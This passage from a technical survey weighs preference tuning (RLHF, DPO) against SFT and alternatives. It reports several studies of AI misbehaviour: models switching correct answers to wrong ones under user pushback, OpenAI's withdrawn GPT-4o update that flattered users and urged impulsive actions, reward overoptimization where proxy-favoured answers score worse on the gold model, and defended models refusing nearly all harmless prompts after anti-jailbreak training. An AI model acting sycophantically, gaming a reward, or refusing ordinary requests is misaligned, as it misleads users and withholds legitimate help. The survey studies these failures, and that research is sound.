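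Both RLHF and DPO can teach a model to refuse by changing only the first few tokens of its answers. If the SFT checkpoint begins with a refusal half the time, a tuned model can refuse every time by changing only the opening, at a KL divergence of just log 2, or about 0.69. The model then stops generating answers that start by complying, so RLHF can't reward it for recovering from them. DPO's loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a large enough change to the first few can separate the chosen answer from the rejected one. After that, the pair has little further influence on training.

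The models Qi and colleagues examined included Llama 2's chat model, which had been through both supervised safety training and several rounds of RLHF. A preference stage is therefore not enough to prevent the problem, though this result doesn't show whether SFT alone would have been worse. Supervised training on a new kind of data, answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, did help.

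Tests with automated attacks also show that preference-tuned models remain vulnerable. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model gave harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests without an attack and 40% under the most effective of five attacks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 17% and 27%.

Le and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations in ways that encourage bad answers and trains it to behave well anyway. This cut the success rate of every attack on Llama 3 to 6% or less, but the model refused 99.6% of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. The researchers' own version uses no harmful prompts. It trains the model on 66 statements about personality traits, for example to agree with "I choose words with care". The resulting model was about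 as robust and lost less general ability, but it still refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts.

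## What preference tuning makes worse

Preference tuning can raise a model's win rate and still make it worse than the SFT checkpoint in ways that the win rate doesn't measure. The tuned model may abandon a correct answer when a user objects, give nearly the same reply every time, or lose some of its earlier skills.

### Giving up correct answers under pressure

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study had answered correctly, and 11 objections such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." They then counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer. In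 a second test, they used six other objections that named a particular wrong option.

| Model | Switches when the user only objects | Switches when the user names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| After RLVR | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| SFT checkpoint, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 98.2% |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
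| SFT checkpoint, then DPO on large-over-small Qwen pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| The same Qwen pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after its official DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO on new Qwen pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

DPO more than doubled Olmo 3's rate. Continued SFT on the same chosen answers raised it less than half as much, and six other contrastive methods left it between 32% and 45%. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers therefore caused most of the harm, as it caused most of the benefit in the experiments with equal data.

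The second column makes the SFT checkpoint look like a much less attractive alternative. The checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time when the user named a wrong option, so DPO could hardly raise that rate. DPO mainly made the model give in to weaker pressure.

Much of the rise came from the delta learning pairs, with a large Qwen model's answers chosen over a small one's. The large model switches 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%, yet the student trained on their answers reached 38.1%, far above either teacher. Blank and colleagues explain this with DPO's implicit reward. If one model *C* writes every chosen answer and another model *R* writes every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

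$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where *p<sub>C</sub>*(*y*) and *p<sub>R</sub>*(*y*) are the probabilities that the two teachers would write the answer *y*. The student learns from the ratio between its teachers, which is about 22 for switching, and not from the level of either one. The toy experiment with bold headings overshot in the same way.

To test the explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates, but one pair contradicts the explanation. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model switches slightly less often than the 4-billion-parameter one (5.3% against 6.7%), so preferring the larger model's answers should have lowered the student's rate. Instead, it rose to 24.5%, and with the labels reversed it fell to 6.6%.

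Student models may also learn something broader from larger models, such as giving more weight to the user's latest message, which would help when the user is right. The smallest Qwen model almost never changed its answer when a user merely objected, but it switched 59% of the time when the user named an option, so its steadiness in the first test probably doesn't reflect independent judgment.

### Why cleaning the data fails

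The preference pairs do not appear to favor sycophantic answers. Only 4% of them contain more than one exchange, and a search found 11 in which a user corrected a fact. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues then tried to find the pairs responsible for the sycophancy, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behavior. The method compares how a pair's two answers differ inside the network with how DPO changed the model. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious of about 260,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

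Training on fewer pairs lowers the rate. With random samples of the delta learning pairs, it was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. But Olmo 3's chat and logic scores also kept rising over most of that range, so a team that stops early gives up some of the gain. Reversing the labels is not a remedy. It lowered the MMLU score from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of the replies ran out of space before naming an option.

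The better remedy is to change which models write the answers. Tülu 3's official pairs came from a broad pool of models with GPT-4o as judge, and DPO on them lowered the sycophancy rate. GPT-judged pairs alone also caused less than half of Olmo 3's rise. However, they require a judge, and in the Olmo 3 team's trials they gave a lower average score than the combined data. A team should at least test the intended teachers for sycophancy before generating a dataset, which takes little effort.

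All the student models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions were fairly easy and had definite answers. The results may not carry over to flattery, or to cases where a user wants approval for a bad plan.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

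OpenAI trains such models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

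This is stronger evidence about which judgments to train on than about preference tuning itself. The version that OpenAI restored had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI published no sycophancy rates for either version or for an SFT checkpoint. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, one reward signal restrained the sycophancy that another encouraged.

The case also shows how ordinary testing can miss this harm. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, and it released the update. User preferences were part of both the training signal and the test, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests, give more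 weight to testers' impressions and hold back a launch over a model's behavior even when the usage figures look good. These changes require more staff time and slow releases.

### Overoptimization

A thumbs-up and a reward model's score are both imperfect measures of a good answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes a reward model's score too far. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then tuned an SFT model to raise a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

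The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big]}$$

where *d* measures how far the tuned model has moved from the SFT checkpoint, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The checkpoint itself has a score of zero.

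With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the slope of the curve, *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, is zero when log *d* = 1.5. The best distance is therefore about 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, where the gold score is 1.79. The score falls to about 1.1 at twice that distance and to zero at 12.2, beyond which the tuned model is worse than the SFT checkpoint. Under this formula, the break-even point is always at *e* ≈ 2.7 times the best distance, or about 7.4 times the best KL divergence.

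In a related experiment, for example, the team had the model generate many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With ten answers, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

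Larger reward models reduced *b*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labeled comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did only slightly better than guessing, and training four times on the same 2,000 did not help. A team with a very small labeling budget may therefore be unable to train a usable reward model.

A stronger KL penalty, the usual safeguard, kept the model closer to the checkpoint but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also expect that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model between rounds would raise the attainable score, though each round would require more annotation. Because their gold standard was itself a model of human preferences,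 the experiment leaves out errors that people make, such as preferring an answer that only looks right.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO can also overoptimize, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell with distance from the SFT checkpoint, and the formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these curves. With a weak constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. A team that trains on the whole dataset by default may therefore be using extra compute to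 make its model worse.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the relative probability of the two answers in each labelled pair, not on the probability of answers outside the dataset. Suppose there are three possible answers, all equally likely at first, and two labels, one that ranks the first answer above the second and one that ranks the second above the first. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. That is true of a model that gives each of them 50%, but also of a model that gives each almost nothing and nearly always writes the third answer, which neither label includes.

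Overoptimization was worst in the 1-billion-parameter model and milder in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where IPO showed little or none. A length penalty did not eliminate it. Teams can address it by saving checkpoints during training, trying several values of β and comparing the answers. They need to generate and judge answers because the DPO loss and the accuracy on preference pairs had almost no relationship to win rates. Newer variants adjust the constraint during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports better peak performance than ordinary DPO, and *AlphaDPO* (2024) found only a modest decline in performance as its model moved away from its starting checkpoint. Teams still need to test both on their own data.

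### Less variety

A model that concentrates on high-scoring answers tends to give less varied ones. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT and found that RLHF generalized better to new kinds of input but reduced variety, both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts.

The size of the loss depends on what SFT has left. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. They measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using a model that turns sentences into vectors. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage:

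| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, which used reasoning examples from only two teacher models. DPO then removed about a tenth of the variety that remained. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources and preserved more variety, but DPO removed over a third of it. Both models ended with about the same variety.

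Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from mistakes the model no longer made. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and 83% remained on IFEval, a test of instruction following. DPO slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and coding tasks.

The loss of variety matters most for open-ended work. For story prompts, 16 stories from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with 2.6 for the finished models. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The finished models are therefore better for someone who wants one story, but they give fewer distinct options to anyone who asks for sixteen ideas or plans to sample many answers and keep the best.

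Part of the cause is the objective, which favors high-reward answers by design. Preference data may also contribute. According to *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), DPO picks up typicality bias, a leaning toward familiar-sounding text, from its preference data. When people disagree, training on a single reward can also make the model favor the majority's preference almost exclusively.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, doesn't restore the variety that training removed, according to work that Karouzos and colleagues cite. Changing the KL penalty can help. The ordinary penalty discourages the tuned model from giving answers that the checkpoint would rarely give, while a "forward" KL penalty discourages it from dropping answers that the checkpoint gives often. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that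 the forward version restores variety but lowers quality. The paper instead adds a reward for exploring different word choices, and reports more variety than ordinary RLHF at about the same quality. This result is promising, but the method adds to an already complicated training loop. For a team that uses DPO, broader SFT data and a lighter preference stage are easier to try.

Better generalization could make up for some lost variety, but later studies suggest a team may not need reinforcement learning to get it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training data had varied prompts and worked-out reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) got a similar result with a carefully mixed dataset and as many generated answers as reinforcement learning used. Neither paper tested preference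 tuning, so they don't overturn what Kirk and colleagues found. They are still a reason to try more varied SFT data before adding a second training stage to improve generalization.

### Lost capabilities

While building InstructGPT, OpenAI found that RLHF lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that each update also trained the model to predict ordinary documents. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes the reduction as substantial.

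The repair did not reduce labelers' preference for the model, but it required extra computation and reduced RLHF's gain on TruthfulQA, most of all for the smallest model. OpenAI's main comparison for the tax was with GPT-3, so it doesn't isolate the losses that came after SFT.

Recent measurements against the SFT checkpoint show a small loss of knowledge, if any. In Blank and colleagues' tests, DPO changed the MMLU score from 56.3% to 57.5% for Olmo 3 7B Instruct and from 57.6% to 57.5% for Tülu 3 8B. Part of the Olmo gain comes from fewer replies being cut off for length. The losses described earlier were also no more than about 3 points, both on knowledge in Feuer and colleagues' tests and on following exact instructions in the Olmo 3 Think models.

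Most teams can accept these losses if the chat gains are real. Where the losses are too large, a team can mix SFT steps into the preference stage, the modern counterpart of OpenAI's repair. Fernando and colleagues did this with almost no extra training time, but the team still has to keep its SFT data and tune the proportions.

### Confidence and inherited opinions

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so answers it gives 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. The SFT loss rewards calibration because it trains the model to match the frequencies in its data, but the RLHF objective doesn't.

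Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and nothing in the question shows which is right. A calibrated SFT model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. By the formula for the ideal tuned model, A's probability rises to 78% with β = 1 and to 99% with β = 0.1. When sampling answers, the model with β = 0.1 is right about 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the SFT model, but it gives A a probability of 99% when A is right only 70% of the time.

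There is little evidence on how much DPO worsens calibration relative to an SFT checkpoint. In the closest study, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions where two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied each group's share of the data from 0% to 100% and found that DPO produced high confidence across the mixtures. Because opinions have no correct answer, this shows that DPO sharpens probabilities but doesn't establish that it worsens calibration. A stronger KL penalty should limit the effect, but would also reduce the gain in reward. A team that needs reliable probabilities could also take them from the SFT checkpoint, but would then have to run two models.

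The same experiments show that DPO is poor at removing a slant left by SFT. Liu and colleagues started from eleven SFT checkpoints whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all of them to an even balance. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they began, and it corrected an extreme slant only when the data had a clear majority of opposing opinions. SFT was no safer to begin with, since both methods exaggerated any imbalance in the data. But a team that finds a slant in its SFT checkpoint would do better to fix it with more SFT before starting preference tuning.

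## Alternatives to a preference stage

A team that wants to avoid these harms, or the work of a preference stage, has other ways to improve an SFT checkpoint. It can collect better demonstrations, or have the model answer each prompt several times and keep the best answer. If a program can check the answers, the team can also go straight from SFT to RLVR.

### Better supervised data

The best-known argument for stopping after SFT comes from LIMA (2023), a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. According to Jiang and colleagues, the examples were varied and high-quality, and the model's alignment was comparable to that of much larger models. People also compared LIMA's answers with those of an RLHF-trained model, but the two had different base models, so the comparison can't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA.

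LIMA is often cited for the claim that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. If so, a good prompt should achieve much of the same effect. In OpenAI's tests, prompting GPT-3 with worked examples achieved some of that effect, but labelers still ranked the prompted model below the SFT model. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't favor SFT over preference tuning, because one could still bring out abilities from pretraining more reliably than the other.

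The choice of demonstrations can matter as much as a preference stage. While developing Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then tried adding up to 100,000 examples of other kinds:

| SFT data | Average of 9 benchmarks | AlpacaEval | IFEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 39.2 | 19.0 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| With chat prompts from real users | 44.2 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 28.7 |
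| With exact instructions | 45.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
| With safety examples | 40.9 | 33.0 | 40.9 | 31.7 |

The chat examples raised the AlpacaEval score by 19.5 points, nearly as much as DPO later added to the 7B Instruct model. But the starting point was very weak because the model had seen almost no ordinary conversation, and even the safety examples raised the score by 14 points. Three of the additions lowered the coding score, so better supervised data involves trade-offs too.

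These gains shrink as the SFT data improves. The later 7B development model's average fell from 70.3 to 64.5 after more SFT on answers from a large Qwen model, even though Qwen averages 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect these answers were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. DPO with the same answers as the chosen responses raised the average to 72.9. A team with a rough SFT dataset should therefore improve that dataset first, and has more reason to try preference pairs once it has used the best demonstrations it can get.

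### Keeping the best of several answers

In best-of-*n* sampling, the SFT checkpoint writes *n* answers to a prompt, a reward model or another checker scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, so it can't lose any skills. But every query requires *n* answers and *n* scores.

In the toy example with three answers, the checkpoint gives the best answer, B, 30% of the time. With a perfect judge, best-of-*n* returns B with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 51% for two samples, 66% for three and 94% for eight. Three samples are therefore enough to beat RLHF with β = 1, which reached 59%. But if the checkpoint gives an answer only once in a million tries, best-of-16 would still return it only about 16 times in a million.

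One can also calculate how far best-of-*n* moves from the checkpoint. Rank all possible answers by score, and let *u* be the fraction of the checkpoint's probability that lies below a given answer. If there are no ties and each answer is individually rare, best-of-*n* makes that answer *n u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-*n* returns gives the KL divergence:

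$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 samples, the divergence is about 1.8. Reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 samples. Best-of-*n* therefore makes most of its progress with the first few samples, and further progress takes many more. It stays close to the checkpoint, which limits the damage from a bad reward model, although Gao and colleagues' proxy chose a tornado as the answer to their riddle with only a hundred samples.

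A team can also combine best-of-*n* with training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to spot doubtful claims in answers from Gemma 3 12B and to score the model's attempts to withdraw or correct them. Reinforcement learning on these scores, together with best-of-32 sampling of the corrections, cut hallucinations by 58%. The reduction was only slightly smaller without the sampling.

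Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it accounted for 35 of the 58 points, apparently because the model then made fewer mistakes in what followed. The same monitoring and corrections gave a reduction of roughly 31% on the original model, without further training. If a classifier can detect a specific fault with little compute, a team could try monitoring before it trains anything. However, Gemma had already been through its developer's full training, so these results don't show how sampling compares with a preference stage on an SFT checkpoint.

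Sampling also works better with some checkpoints than others. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares SFT with a form of RLVR, using the same 7-billion-parameter math model and the same dataset. On the Minerva quantitative problems, the RLVR model was right on its first attempt 40.8% of the time, against 36.0% for the SFT model. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 66.9% of the problems at least once and the RLVR model 55.2%. A team that plans to sample heavily might do better with the SFT model, provided it has a checker that can find a right answer among 256.

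### Turning the best answers into SFT data

Rejection sampling does the extra sampling in a single training run instead of at every query. A model writes several answers to each training prompt, a checker discards the bad ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model on the rest. As the toy example showed, this filtering uses judgments of quality without RLHF or DPO.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models that solve reasoning problems with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. A teacher model tried each problem several times, translating it into constraints and running them through Z3. The team kept only attempts that reached the right answer and used Z3 meaningfully. If each attempt is acceptable with probability *z*, then *K* attempts yield at least one acceptable attempt with probability 1 − (1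 − *z*)<sup>*K*</sup>. A teacher that succeeds on 10% of attempts gives a usable example for 81% of problems if it tries each one 16 times.

Whether the saved examples contained full attempts or only final answers mattered more than how strictly they were filtered. On five hard benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on full attempts got all four of its sampled answers right on 40.9% of problems. Dropping the checks on whether the constraints were meaningful and matched the problem lowered this only to 40.3%, while training on final answers alone lowered it to 12.6%.

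Training also made answers much cheaper than repeated sampling did. On another 180 problems, the 4-billion-parameter models performed as follows:

| Model | Answers per problem | At least one right | All right | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 84.8% | 39.5% | 110,900 |
| Before training | 16 | 91.1% | 13.9% | 443,700 |
| After training | 1 | 86.9% | 86.9% | 16,700 |
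| After training | 4 | 94.8% | 74.3% | 66,900 |

With 16 answers, the untrained model almost always gets at least one right, but a user still needs a way to find it. One answer from the trained model is right 86.9% of the time and uses about a twenty-seventh as many tokens. Because the untrained model here is the one before SFT, the reduction in tokens comes from both training stages.

### Narrow tasks with a fixed format

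A model with one narrow job may have little left to learn after SFT. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six models to answer questions in English and Hindi from numbered passages, citing the passages they used. After SFT, Pandya trained them with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and favors those with above-average rewards. The rewards came from automatic checks of facts, citations and length, so the study tests reinforcement learning after SFT but not training on preference pairs.

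In the table, citation F1 measures how well the model's citations match the expected ones, and FactScore is another model's estimate of how consistent the answers are with the passages. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Citation F1 after SFT | Change after GRPO | FactScore after SFT | Change after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 250M | 0.902 | 0.000 | 0.096 | +0.002 |
| Flan-T5, 780M | 0.896 | −0.001 | 0.084 | 0.000 |
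| Flan-T5, 3B | 0.898 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.362 | −0.003 | 0.401 | −0.008 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.226 | +0.003 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.768 | +0.004 | 0.151 | +0.004 |

Pandya suggests four possible reasons why GRPO did so little:

- Citations were already nearly perfect after SFT and hallucinations rare, which left little reward to gain.
- The KL penalty may have kept the models too close to the SFT checkpoint.
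- The reward for citations was mostly all-or-nothing, so it gave little guidance to a model that already cited consistently.
- Training lasted only 500 steps with four answers each, or 2,000 answers in total.

The near-perfect citations can't fully explain the result. GRPO hardly changed FactScore, even though FactScore was far from its maximum in every model and factual consistency had one of the largest weights in the reward. For five of the six models, the reward at the end of training was below its earlier peak, which suggests that the training was not working well. Pandya doesn't claim that the result holds in other settings.

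The Llama model failed for another reason. After SFT it cited passages in Hindi but never in English, and GRPO didn't restore its English citations. GRPO compares the four answers in a group, so if none of them contains a citation, the reward for citing can't favor any of them. This is a small example of the cold-start problem, and better demonstrations would be the natural remedy.

High scores on format can also hide poor quality. Pandya removed the cited passage from the input and counted how often the citation disappeared, as it should if the model relied on that passage. Mistral's citation disappeared 77% of the time before any training and never after SFT, although its citation score had improved. A team should run a test like this before it decides that SFT is enough for a narrow task.

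*R3* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to evaluate answers. RLVR brought modest but consistent gains over SFT on the same 14,000 examples, but took about 112 GPU hours, compared with 8 for SFT. Using half the examples for SFT and the other half for RLVR took about 40 GPU hours and worked about as well as SFT on all of them, so the extra stage was a poor use of a limited budget for this task.

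### When a program can check the answer

For mathematics and code, a team can use RLVR instead of preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO still helps before reinforcement learning. They trained the 7B Olmo 3 Think model with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. Programs computed most of the rewards, but an AI judge scored the chat answers.

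| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| BigBenchHard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGIEval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
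| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| **Average** | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, RLVR alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0. They look complementary, because combining them kept most of each gain and because DPO was better for code while RLVR was better for following exact instructions.

After reinforcement learning, the SFT model scored higher than the DPO model on two benchmarks in the table, ZebraLogic and IFEval, although Ettinger and colleagues write that it never overtook the DPO model. Both margins are half a point or less, which is within the noise. About a third of the DPO model's overall lead of 2.2 points comes from GPQA, and without that benchmark the lead is 1.6 points. The scores come from a single evaluation run.

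The DPO model probably led because it had more correct answers to build on. It solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model produces one. This also suggests that DPO did more than make the model's usual answers more consistent. But the DPO model had received extra training and extra data from Qwen. The SFT model came close on AIME 2025 without these, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have caught up if the team had put the same resources into a longer RLVR run.

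A program's verdicts can also supply the preference pairs. For Sequent-Prover, Ganguly and colleagues followed SFT with DPO, choosing attempts that passed every check over attempts that failed or that reached the right answer without good use of Z3. No person or AI judge had to compare them. They tested the models on 7,254 problems with four answers each:

| Model | Accuracy: start → SFT → DPO | All four answers right: start → SFT → DPO |
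|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6 → 96.0 → 97.0 | 64.1 → 89.2 → 91.7 |
| 9B | 94.8 → 97.2 → 97.7 | 85.8 → 92.3 → 93.4 |
| 27B | 99.1 → 98.9 → 99.5 | 97.7 → 97.1 → 98.6 |

For the two smaller models, SFT accounted for most of the improvement. DPO raised accuracy by a point or less and reliability by 1.1 to 2.5 points. It had a larger effect on the share of answers that were both correct and backed by a valid check, which rose by 4 to 5 points on average across benchmarks. That could matter to someone who needs to audit the reasoning.

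However, more SFT produced some of the same gain. On the five hard benchmarks, the model got all four answers right on 40.9% of problems before further training, 44.0% after continued SFT, and 43.9% after DPO with the same amount of training computation. DPO's average accuracy was higher, 60.3% to 59.1%, but that is a small lead for a test of 1,000 problems. The demonstrations here had already passed strict checks, so the model could still improve by imitating them, whereas in the Olmo 3 experiment further imitation no longer helped.

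Drawing on experience with small clusters, Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a team needs preference tuning when taste matters and no program can check quality, as with tone or helpfulness in chat. Verma adds that the team can usually skip the stage if the goal is correctness and a program can check it. One exception is a web agent that talks to users. Because it has to be both correct and pleasant, Verma trains it with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

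The rule is a sensible starting point, but the Olmo 3 results show that DPO can help even on skills a program can check. Verma also assumes that the team starts from a model that already follows instructions. Many such models have been through a preference stage at the company that released them, so a team that skips its own may still benefit from the company's, unlike a team that does its own SFT on a base model.

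RLVR also has faults that resemble those of preference tuning. A program can check the wrong thing, which is why the training score in one of Verma's runs held at about 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In another test, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three points. *The Invisible Leash* found a much larger trade-off of the same kind.

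On-policy distillation is another possible stage between SFT and RLVR. The model generates its own answers and is trained to match a stronger teacher model's probabilities for each token. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares this with SFT on the same training examples. RLVR stopped improving by step 100 when it started from the SFT checkpoints, but was still improving at step 260 when it started from the distilled ones. Starting RLVR from the distilled checkpoint at step 50 led to a final accuracy of 43.1%, while starting from later checkpoints, which had begun to get worse, led to 38.5–40.8%. The method requires access to a stronger teacher's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. The comparison also doesn't include DPO, so it can't show whether distillation or DPO is the better preparation for RLVR.

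### How developers now use preference judgments

Ettinger and colleagues say that most recent reasoning-model projects left out a separate preference stage, with SmolLM3 as an exception. They explain that earlier work had treated preference tuning mainly as a way to match human values and tastes, so teams that wanted stronger reasoning saw little use for it. Their own results are a good reason to reconsider leaving it out.

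Two well-known pipelines alternate SFT and reinforcement learning instead. As Verma summarizes them, DeepSeek-R1 began with SFT on a small set of long worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning. Its developers then used rejection sampling to select the model's best answers for another round of SFT, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Qwen3 also started with SFT on long reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage that combined its abilities, and general reinforcement learning.

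A model can still learn from preferences without a DPO stage. R1's last round, for example, also included preference reward models. For chat, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge to score each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

A team that scores single answers doesn't need to collect pairs, but *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that such scores are noisy. A model trained on a score for one quality can also do worse on others. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues multiplied their probes' score by an AI judge's ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic, so a correction that failed on either received a low score.

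Moving preferences into the reinforcement learning stage makes most sense for a team that already plans to run RLVR, since it can add a judge to a system that generates and scores answers anyway. A team without such a system would have to build one just to avoid DPO, which is much simpler to run.

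## What the stage costs and when it breaks even

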